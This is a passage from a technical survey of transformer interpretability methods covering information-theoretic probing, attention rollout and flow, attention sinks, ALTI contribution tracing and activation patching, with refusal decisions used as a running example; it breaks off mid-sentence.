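The same problem affects redundancy between layers. Suppose the decision $D$ is the next token and the model always picks the most probable one. Each whole layer then determines $D$. For two layers $A$ and $B$,

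$$I(D;A) = I(D;B) = I(D;A,B) = H(D),$$

and the lower limit on redundancy is $H(D)+H(D)-H(D) = H(D)$. Any two whole layers are fully redundant about the decision, in every transformer and under every definition without negative parts. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, meet this problem when they ask which layers a vision-language model can skip. They note that informational redundancy between layers is not very meaningful because each layer is a deterministic function of the one before, though it can still be useful for comparing tokens.

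The top cell at the last position is also guaranteed to determine the next token. The model normalises this vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token, and picks the token with the highest score. A linear probe can copy this step, so a near-perfect probe score there doesn't show where the model makes its decision.

### When the model writes before it decides

A model often writes many tokens before it decides, for instance when it reasons at length before refusing. If it samples those tokens at random, the prompt determines only the probability of a refusal. Suppose half of the prompts lead to refusal in 80% of runs and the other half in 20%. As in the earlier calculation, 0.72 of the outcome's 1 bit of uncertainty remains even when the prompt is known exactly, so no cell in the prompt can contain more than 0.28 bits about the outcome, however it is read.

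The remaining information enters with the sampled tokens. Each one adds a new column of cells, and a token such as "Unfortunately" may remove most of the uncertainty about the decision. A probe at the tenth token of the reply can therefore be better than any probe on the prompt. Even for an unlimited reader, the available information now depends on the position, but it still doesn't depend on the layer, because every layer identifies the text written so far.

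### Usable information

To make the question about layers meaningful, we have to limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper fixes a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers, and defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any of them can achieve:

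$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest loss a reader in $\mathcal V$ can achieve without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, usable information can be lower than mutual information, but it is never negative.

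The loss of a linear probe therefore gives a lower bound on mutual information, which may be very loose, and an estimate of how much information a linear reader can use. The second is more dependable. Xu and colleagues prove that for a class of predictors of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise with depth. Suppose one cell in the access-code example contains the stored digit $a$ and the typed digit $b$ as two separate numbers. The digits match when both are 0 or both are 1. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates these cases from the others, and the best linear probe does no better than guessing. The cell has 1 bit of mutual information with the verdict and 0 bits of linearly usable information. The feed-forward block then computes a third number,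 $c = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both digits are 1. Now

$$\text{match} = 1 - a - b + 2c$$

is a weighted sum, and a linear probe can extract the whole bit. The block added nothing that wasn't already determined by $a$ and $b$, but it did work that a linear reader can't do.

Usable information can also fall in later layers. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, gave models a text that contained the answer to a question, then applied each model's own output step to its intermediate layers. In Llama models, the information about the answer that this step could use was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the last. In their illustration, the correct answer "Google" is the most probable token at layer 26, but the model finally answers "Apple". Since the model produces its answer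 by applying the same step to the last layer, the loss affects what it writes, even though the last layer still identifies the text that contains the answer.

How well a linear probe works also depends on where within a layer it reads. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, averaging the vectors over positions. In language models, a good fixed choice was the normalisation step before the feed-forward block, 60% of the way through the network. On average, probing there achieved 86% of the improvement over the final layer that was possible at the best location. A normalisation step only rescales the vector it receives, so its output can't contain more mutual information than that vector. Any advantage comes from putting the information in a form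 that a linear probe can use more easily.

### Conditional probing

Separate probes on two cells don't show whether one cell's vector adds information to the other's. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on both vectors joined together and another on the second vector alone, with zeros in place of the first. How much lower the loss is with both vectors estimates what the first adds to the second.

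With an unlimited reader, a conditional probe would measure $I(Y;X_1|X_2)$, which equals $U_1 + S$. This is the same total that is lost when the first cell is erased, and the probe can't separate its unique and synergistic parts. When one cell holds the verdict and another the language, the first adds 1 bit given the second, all of it unique under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. Once the typed digit is known, the stored digit also adds 1 bit about whether the two match, but all of it is synergistic. A linear conditional probe would miss this second bit, so the result here also depends on the class of readers chosen.

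Simply subtracting the two cells' separate scores gives something different:

$$I(Y;X_1) - I(Y;X_2) = U_1 - U_2.$$

Hewitt and colleagues computed both quantities for ELMo, using the original word vectors as the second source. For coarse parts of speech, the difference in scores fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second, while the conditional value fell from 0.22 to 0.20. Subtracting the difference in scores from the conditional value gives $U_2 + S$, the amount the word vector would add to each layer, which is 0.02 bits at the first layer and 0.04 at the second. About half of the 0.04-bit drop in the difference was therefore loss of information that the word alone provides, and the other half was loss of what the context contributes. This also helps explain why Hewitt and Liang's two scores ranked the layers differently. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information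 that the word doesn't supply also lasted into deeper layers than ordinary probes had suggested.

The same subtraction for ELMo's first layer on a sentiment task gives −0.01 bits. The true value can't be negative, because a probe can always ignore an extra input. So differences of a hundredth of a bit are too small to interpret in this experiment.

### A peak in the middle layers

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) reports that mutual information about the correct next token rises through a language model, peaks in the intermediate layers, and then falls. In a small GPT-2 model trained on number sequences, the estimate was 0.27 at layer 10 and 0.019 at layer 12, the last. The correct next token may differ from the one the model picks.

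They used no probe. Their estimator takes the vectors at the last position for a set of examples, scales each to length 1, and computes the similarity of every pair. This gives a matrix $G_Z$ for one layer. The embeddings of the correct tokens give a second matrix, $G_Y$. With each matrix scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, the entropy is $H(G) = -\text{tr}(G\log G)$, which is high when the examples are spread out and low when they are all alike. The estimate is

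$$I(Z;Y) \approx H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_Z \circ G_Y),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. It is high when examples with similar activations also have similar next tokens.

The low value at layer 12 must underestimate the mutual information. At that layer, the model correctly answered 93% of sequences of the kind it was trained on. If the 13 possible answers to these sequences are equally common, their entropy is 3.7 bits, and a guess that is wrong 7% of the time leaves at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty. The top cell must therefore contain at least 3.1 bits about the correct answer on these sequences. On the full test set, which also included unfamiliar kinds of sequence, 72% accuracy still implies more than 1 bit.

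The estimate could be this low because the vectors at the last layer point in nearly the same direction. The estimator would then assign high similarity to every pair, although a linear readout could still use the small differences. The researchers found the same trend with two other similarity measures, but nearly parallel vectors would affect those in the same way.

The peak is therefore better understood as a change in how the information is arranged. Reading the same cells with a different method gives a different result. When Chang and colleagues had the model answer directly from an intermediate layer, overall accuracy kept rising, from 55% at layer 10 to 66% and then 72%, while accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell from 57% to 50% over the same layers. These accuracies give some support to their conclusion that later layers specialise in the training data, without relying on a fall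 in mutual information.

They also measured information about a reference summary while models wrote 50 tokens. The estimate grew as the text got longer, as we would expect if sampled tokens add information. It again peaked before the last layers.

### What two accurate probes imply

Published results often give a probe's accuracy without its loss, but accuracy also provides a lower bound. The probe's guess is a function of the cell, so it can't contain more information about the decision than the cell does. If a yes-or-no decision is balanced and the guess is wrong with probability $e$, then

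$$I(D;X) \;\ge\; 1 - h(e), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

At 95% accuracy, $h(0.05) = 0.286$, and the cell contains at least 0.714 bits. Two such cells together can't provide more than 1 bit. The lower limit on redundancy then gives

$$R \;\ge\; 0.714 + 0.714 - 1 \approx 0.43 \text{ bits}$$

under every definition without negative parts. An intuitive reason is that two probes that are each wrong on 5% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of them. The same figures limit what either cell can add to the other, $U_1 + S$, to 0.286 bits.

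| Accuracy of each probe | Each cell contains at least (bits) | The two cells share at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The guarantee starts at about 89% accuracy, and small differences in accuracy change it substantially. With 200 test examples, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. One standard error lower, at 93.5%, the guaranteed redundancy is only 0.31 bits. The guarantee also requires a balanced target. If a model refuses one request in a hundred, a probe that always predicts compliance is 99% accurate, but its output carries no information about whether the model will refuse.

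Researchers can compute these bounds from the separate probes alone, although they can also train probes in pairs to estimate redundancy directly. The bounds limit what researchers can conclude from a plot of accuracy by layer. If probes reach 95% at twenty layers and 97% at one, the best layer is a sensible place for a monitor, but every pair of these layers shares much of its information about the decision.

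A single cell can also contain several copies of the same information. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split BERT's 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the full vector carried only 2.7. Taken at face value, these estimates imply at least 2.1 nats of redundancy. A probe may then rely on one copy while the model uses another, in which case editing the probe's copy will not affect the model. When the researchers randomly hid parts of the vector while training the probe, forcing it to use all the copies, their edits changed the output of models that had seemed not to use grammar.

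This makes other negative results harder to interpret too. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed internal features that supported a toxicity probe's score but not the model's next-token prediction. In one model the probe's score fell from 103 to 41, but none of the next tokens changed. Those tokens may not have depended on the toxicity information, or the model may have used what remained of it.

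### What inaccurate probes leave open

A low score doesn't guarantee that the information is absent, because the cell may hold it in a form the probe can't use, as with the two digits before the feed-forward block. Even if two cells each have zero mutual information with the decision, the two together may determine it completely, as the stored and typed digits do.

Two cells can also encode a decision jointly through simple addition. Suppose one cell contains the sum of the decision, coded as 0 or 1, and an unrelated number that varies by thousands from prompt to prompt. A second cell contains only the unrelated number. The second cell has no information about the decision, and the first has almost none, because a difference of 1 is tiny compared with the variation. Subtracting the second from the first gives the decision exactly. A linear probe on the joined vectors could therefore recover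 the decision, but a probe on either cell alone could not, however powerful it was.

Testing every pair of cells is possible only for small grids. The 6,400 cells of a 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model form about 20 million pairs, and no pair would reveal a decision that depends on whether three independent digits have an even sum. For a next-token decision, the top cell at the last position must contain the combined information. Before that point, or when the decision lies many tokens ahead, the cells can jointly determine the decision even if every single cell scores low.

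## Do attention weights show where the information came from?

In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves content between positions, and each head's weights show how much it takes from each earlier position. The model already computes these weights, so a researcher who can't probe millions of pairs of cells might hope to trace the weights back from the decision to the few positions that supplied its information.

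A single layer's attention weights aren't enough to show where information came from. In the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of content from many others, so a head that attends to position 40 at layer 20 may be fetching something that came from position 12. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by tracing the weights through every layer down to the input tokens.

### Rollout and flow

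Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start with one attention matrix $W^l$ per layer, averaged over the heads. Row $i$ contains the weights that position $i$ gives to every position, and it sums to 1. Because each layer adds its output to the vector already there, they average each matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the content that stays in place. They then multiply the results through the layers:

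$$A^l = \tfrac12 W^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final vector that rollout assigns to input token $j$. It is the sum, over all paths from $i$ down to $j$, of the product of the weights along each path.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). The second position's weights are (0.8, 0.2) in the first layer and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

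$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.55&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rollout assigns 0.55 of the second position's final state to the first token and 0.45 to the second. The 0.55 is the sum of the contributions from two paths, 0.25 through the first position's middle cell (0.25 × 1) and 0.30 through the second position's middle cell (0.75 × 0.4).

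Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from the final vector to one input token at a time. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token gets 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 and the second gets 0.6. These add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each flow separately. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so attention flow is slow on long prompts.

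Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for instance after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, on sentiment, and compared the scores with the output's sensitivity to small changes in each token's vector. These correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 for the same measure in the small model.

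### What the score leaves out

For each cell it attends to, a head adds the attention weight multiplied by a value vector computed from that cell. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5, but rollout uses only the weights.

Contributions can also cancel. If a head gives equal weight to two positions whose value vectors are equal and opposite, their contributions sum to zero. Rollout still gives both positions positive scores, because its scores are never negative and so can't cancel.

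The rollout formula omits the feed-forward blocks (also called MLP layers), which can erase information that attention has moved or turn it into something new, as when a block compares the two digits in the access-code example. Rollout also treats the attention weights as fixed, although each one depends on the contents of the cells. A token can therefore affect the result by changing where a head attends, even if none of that token's own content moves.

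Rollout also doesn't take the decision into account. It produces one map for the final position, and that map is the same whether we are asking if the model will refuse or which language it will reply in. *DEX-AR* (2026), which uses rollout as a low-compute baseline for models that process images and text, likewise argues that rollout can't capture how attention directly influences the prediction.

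Attention rollout describes a single run on one prompt, and its shares always sum to 1. Mutual information depends on how a cell and the decision vary together over many prompts, so a rollout share of 0.55 does not mean 55% of the information about anything.

### Attention sinks

Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. They warned that in models where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, both methods favour early tokens. The first position can take content only from itself, so any share traced back to it stays there.

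Large language models make this bias much worse, because many of their heads give most of their attention to the first token whatever it says. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines an attention sink as a token that receives very high attention but contains little information. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, almost 80% of all attention goes to the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

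If every later position gives 80% of its attention to the first token at every layer, rollout moves 40% of the remaining score to that token at each layer. After ten layers, the other tokens together have $0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$ of the score. In many models, the first token is a fixed marker that begins every prompt, and no information flows back to it from later positions. Its cells are therefore identical on every prompt and contain exactly 0 bits about any decision, yet rollout assigns 99.4% of the final state to that position.

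The attention sink depends more on how the model works than on the text, and some architectures have little or no sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of the position signal, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, but the head can add almost nothing by attending to a sink with a small value vector.

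*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows that in rollout maps from six language models, the scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

Part of the problem comes from rollout's equal split between attention and the content that stays in place. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) finds that cumulative attention collapses onto the first token if the theory omits residual connections. Including them spreads influence across the text, typically with more at the beginning and end. After a further adjustment for content, its predictions closely matched the influence measured in pretrained models. A more realistic split could therefore prevent the collapse, but it would still leave out the value vectors.

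### Is attention an explanation?

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output began before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could give the same or nearly the same prediction. The objection, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that the output doesn't determine a single attention pattern. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also in 2019. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

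Redundant information would make both sides partly right. If two positions hold the same information, a model can attend to either and make the same prediction. The weights may then correctly show which position the model got the information from in that run, but they don't show that it needed that position.

The early experiments mostly used classifiers, which read a text and assign it a label. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested models that generate text. They increased the attention that four models gave to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) by 16–24%. This had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA. A third model's predictions seemed to get worse, and in the fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled. Replacing function tokens did affect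 predictions, so they concluded that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain. The evidence is thin, because they ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where they found no effect. Extra attention may also add nothing new if the model has already used the token.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares last-layer attention with random scores in a Llama and a Mistral model. Keeping the tokens with high attention preserved more of the original output than keeping tokens chosen by random scores (0.49 against 0.43 in one model and 0.46 against 0.37 in the other). Removing the high-attention tokens did about as much damage as removing tokens chosen by random scores (0.77 against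 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50).

These two tests correspond roughly to different parts of the decomposition. One source alone provides redundant and unique information ($R + U_1$), while removing it loses unique and synergistic information ($U_1 + S$). A list that names only one of several copies of the same information will therefore do well when researchers keep its tokens and badly when they remove them. Either redundancy in the text or a poor ranking could explain Huang and Chan's result. In one of the two models, several gradient-based methods also did no better than random scores on the removal test.

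### Weighting attention by what it adds

Later methods replace the attention weight with a measure of how much each position's vector contributes to the sum. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply three factors: the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the length of the value vector $\tilde v_j$ relative to the output $o_i$, and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

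A negative contribution weight means that the position works against the output's direction. In a test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, value vectors were removed in order of importance to measure how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking tokens by contribution weight identified the important ones best at every removal rate, and ranking by raw attention did worst. The main test excluded sinks because removing them distorts the comparison. Further analysis suggests that sinks function to oppose the combined effect of many weakly attended tokens.

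Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had already introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). It splits the output $y_i$ of an attention block, including the content that stays in place, into one vector $T_j$ for each position. A position's contribution depends on how close its vector is to the whole:

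$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_j\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI scales the contributions to sum to 1 and then multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does.

There is no uniquely correct way to divide a sum of vectors among its terms, so the result depends on the measure. If an output (4, 0) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, −1), ALTI gives the first vector all the credit, because the second is too far from the total. Cunningham and Cirone's formula gives 0.75 and 0.25, and dividing the credit in proportion to length gives 0.69 and 0.31.

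To test ALTI, the researchers removed up to half of each text's tokens, starting with the highest scores, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted answer. They also kept only the high-scoring tokens and recorded the fall again. A good method causes a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second. The table gives both figures for BERT, with the fall after removal first.

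| Method | Short sentiment texts | Film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| Rollout with vector lengths | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.148 / 0.115 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI combines its matrices in the same way as rollout, so much of rollout's weakness comes from the matrices it multiplies. These results are for small models that read a whole text at once. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that the quality of such explanations differs between model families, so ALTI's advantage may not carry over to a current language model. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and, like rollout, gives the same map whatever the answer.

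### Tracing a particular output

ALTI-Logit extends ALTI to measure how much each input token contributes to a particular output. A token's logit, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, is the sum of the amounts that each block adds. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) divide each attention block's amount among the positions it attends to, then use ALTI to trace those amounts to the input tokens. In their illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input word "upon" supplies half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 5 + 1 = 6.

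Contributions can be negative. Subtracting the contribution map for one possible output token from the map for another shows which input tokens favoured the second over the first. An auditor could compare a token that opens a refusal with one that opens a compliant answer. The input-token scores still omit whatever the feed-forward blocks add directly to the logit.

The researchers evaluated ALTI-Logit by checking whether it gave high ranks to the words that determine the grammatically correct continuation, such as "report" in "A report about the Impressionists has". It consistently did this better than gradient methods and a method that erases one word at a time, and it did better than simpler logit tracing when the decisive word was far from the verb. This test measures agreement with grammar, but a model could produce the right verb for another reason, in which case a faithful explanation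 should score badly.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces a graph of cells instead of scoring input tokens. Its algorithm, which includes the feed-forward blocks, starts at the top cell of the chosen position and moves down, keeping each connection whose ALTI-style importance exceeds a threshold. On two tasks in GPT-2 Small, the routes included most of the attention heads that earlier work had found by intervening on activations, along with general-purpose heads active on almost any text. The algorithm took 5 seconds on a task where an automated intervention method needed 8 minutes. The overlap with known heads is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the routes are necessary for the prediction.

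### Using the routes in an audit

Rollout needs only one run of the model and some matrix multiplication, so an auditor can use it on every prompt in a test set. If the value vectors are also available, information flow routes are a better starting point and need little extra computation. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built these routes into an interactive program and tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. One intended use is checking whether a model uses different routes for desired and undesired behaviour.

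Such a list can make a search for joint information feasible, because twenty candidate cells form only 190 pairs to probe. The list may also include cells that probing each cell separately would miss, since a head can retrieve a digit that carries no information about the decision by itself.

The scores don't measure how the candidates' information is related. Equal weights on two cells can occur with full redundancy (two copies of the verdict) or with full synergy (the stored and typed digits). A cell with a low score may still hold a copy that the model didn't use on that prompt.

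The list may also be incomplete in newer architectures such as Qwen3.8-Next, whose layers without attention give rollout no matrix to multiply.

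## Does patching show which positions the decision depends on?

Tracing attention identifies cells that may have supplied the information behind a decision. Activation patching tests a cell by replacing its contents with those from another run and measuring how much the output changes.

Patching is needed because a component can add a lot to the output and still matter little when changed. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which score replies for use in training other models. For each attention and feed-forward block, Nadaf calculated how much the block adds to the score, then measured how much the score changes when the block's activations are replaced with those from a different reply. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

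### Noising and denoising

Patching needs two prompts with different outcomes. In the access-code example, let both digits be 1 in the clean prompt, so that the model releases the file. In the corrupted prompt the stored digit is 0, and the model refuses. A noising experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the vector in the chosen cell with the saved one.
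3. Let the model compute everything that depends on that cell, and record how far the output has moved from the clean result.

Denoising does the reverse, putting a saved clean vector into a corrupted run and recording how much of the clean behaviour returns. For a given pair of prompts, noising tests whether a cell's clean contents are necessary for the outcome, and denoising tests whether they are sufficient. Researchers usually measure the output as the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens.

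Patching cell by cell can give a more specific map than a probe. Noising the lowest cells at the stored digit's position changes the decision. Above the layer where an attention head copies the digit to another position, noising the stored digit's position has no effect, even though a probe could still read the digit there. From that layer on, the decision depends on the activations at the typed digit's position.

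The map also depends on the choice of prompts. The typed digit is 1 in both prompts, so the cells at its position are identical until the copied digit arrives, and swapping them does nothing. A researcher who used only this pair would conclude that the typed digit's lower cells don't matter. Patching too many cells at once is also uninformative. Replacing a complete row of the grid always reproduces the other run's decision, because the rest of the calculation depends only on that row.

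### Parallel copies and joint requirements

Suppose two cells hold 1 in the clean prompt, which the model refuses, and 0 in the corrupted prompt, which it answers. The model might refuse if either cell holds 1 (OR) or only if both do (AND).

| Arrangement | Noise one cell | Noise both | Denoise one cell | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| AND | Complies | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

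In the OR arrangement, noising either cell alone has no effect because the other copy is enough. In the AND arrangement, denoising either cell alone has no effect because the other requirement is still missing.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this asymmetry to circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. Noising can recover every part of an AND arrangement but not every part of an OR, and denoising does the opposite. Both can recover parts whose effects add. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they are likely to miss some of the parallel paths. Chen and colleagues run both, and assign connections that appear only under noising to ANDs and those that appear only under denoising to ORs. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined paths for different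 functions that the task required. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which examines the pitfalls of relying on a fixed map of a model during post-training, also combines noising and denoising.

Whether an arrangement counts as AND or OR depends on which prompt is clean. In the earlier example, the model refuses only if a request is about a dangerous pathogen and asks for instructions. If the clean prompt meets both conditions, noising either one changes the decision. If it meets neither, noising one still leaves the model complying, so the same two cells look like interchangeable copies.

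Noising and denoising can also both miss positions that the decision depends on. If a model follows the majority of three copies, noising one leaves two correct copies, and denoising one restores only one. Neither changes the decision, although the three copies together determine it.

### Causal tracing and editing

Kevin Meng and colleagues used denoising in 2022 to study where GPT models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. It then restores clean activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token brought back much of the answer's probability. The team then changed facts by editing feed-forward weights in those layers.

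*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Across several editing methods and several versions of the editing problem, tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in how well the edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number of representations that tracing restores, made little difference to this result.

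This doesn't make the tracing results wrong. Denoising shows that a cell's contents are enough to restore an answer in a damaged run, whereas an edit has to replace the answer in an undamaged one. The residual stream carries the relevant content through many layers, so there may be many places to write a new answer. A tracing map is therefore weak evidence about where to intervene to remove something from a model.

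### The interaction effect

The most detailed evidence on how patching effects combine comes from a small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend from the last position to the correct name and raise its logit.

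Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $M$ a head. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt while the head has its corrupted activation. Then

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \quad\text{(denoising)}$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \quad\text{(noising)}$$

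$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the part that passes through the head alone while everything around it stays corrupted. The natural indirect effect (NIE) also includes the interaction (INT), which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Any head's effect can depend on the rest of the model, because the residual stream and the other heads in the layer carry information around it. If we count a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, each cell in the OR arrangement has a pure effect of 1, an interaction of −1 and a noising effect of 0. In the AND arrangement, each cell has a pure effect of 0, an interaction of 1 and a noising effect of 1.

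The interaction can make a head with a large pure effect look unimportant under noising. The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 reduces its noising effect to 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Ranking by pure effect can understate other heads. Head L5H5, which helps to detect that a name is repeated, has the second-largest noising effect, 1.082, but a pure effect of only 0.020. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring this head alone gives it nothing to detect.

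Like the tests that remove or keep tokens, noising corresponds roughly to $U_1 + S$ and denoising to $U_1 + R$, so the interaction corresponds roughly to $S - R$. An interaction of zero may therefore mean that opposite effects cancel, as it may when $S - R$ is zero. This is only an analogy, because patching effects are measured in logits for particular pairs of prompts, not in bits.

### When the interaction is large

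The interaction is a difference between two differences, so calculus turns it into a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z\in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head. $\Psi$ is the function that turns the residual stream into the output. $\bar H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region $P$ whose corners are the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if $\Psi$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs throughout $P$. It tends to be small when the prompts are very similar.

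The measurements fit this. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between heads' noising and pure effects was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names with no repetition. It was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a task about which years come later in GPT-2 XL.

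Choosing very similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it can hide components that respond to what the prompts share. With swapped names, noising leaves all four heads in L5H5's group out of the top 26, because both prompts contain a repeated name. A method that works on artificial test models may also fail on a trained one. In 99 of 129 transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs to test interpretability methods, the interaction was practically zero for every component.

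### Groups of components

When several components are noised at once, the effects of the individual components need not add up to the effect of the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the difference. If $Y(C)$ is the output of the clean run with every component in $C$ noised, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the output with none noised, then

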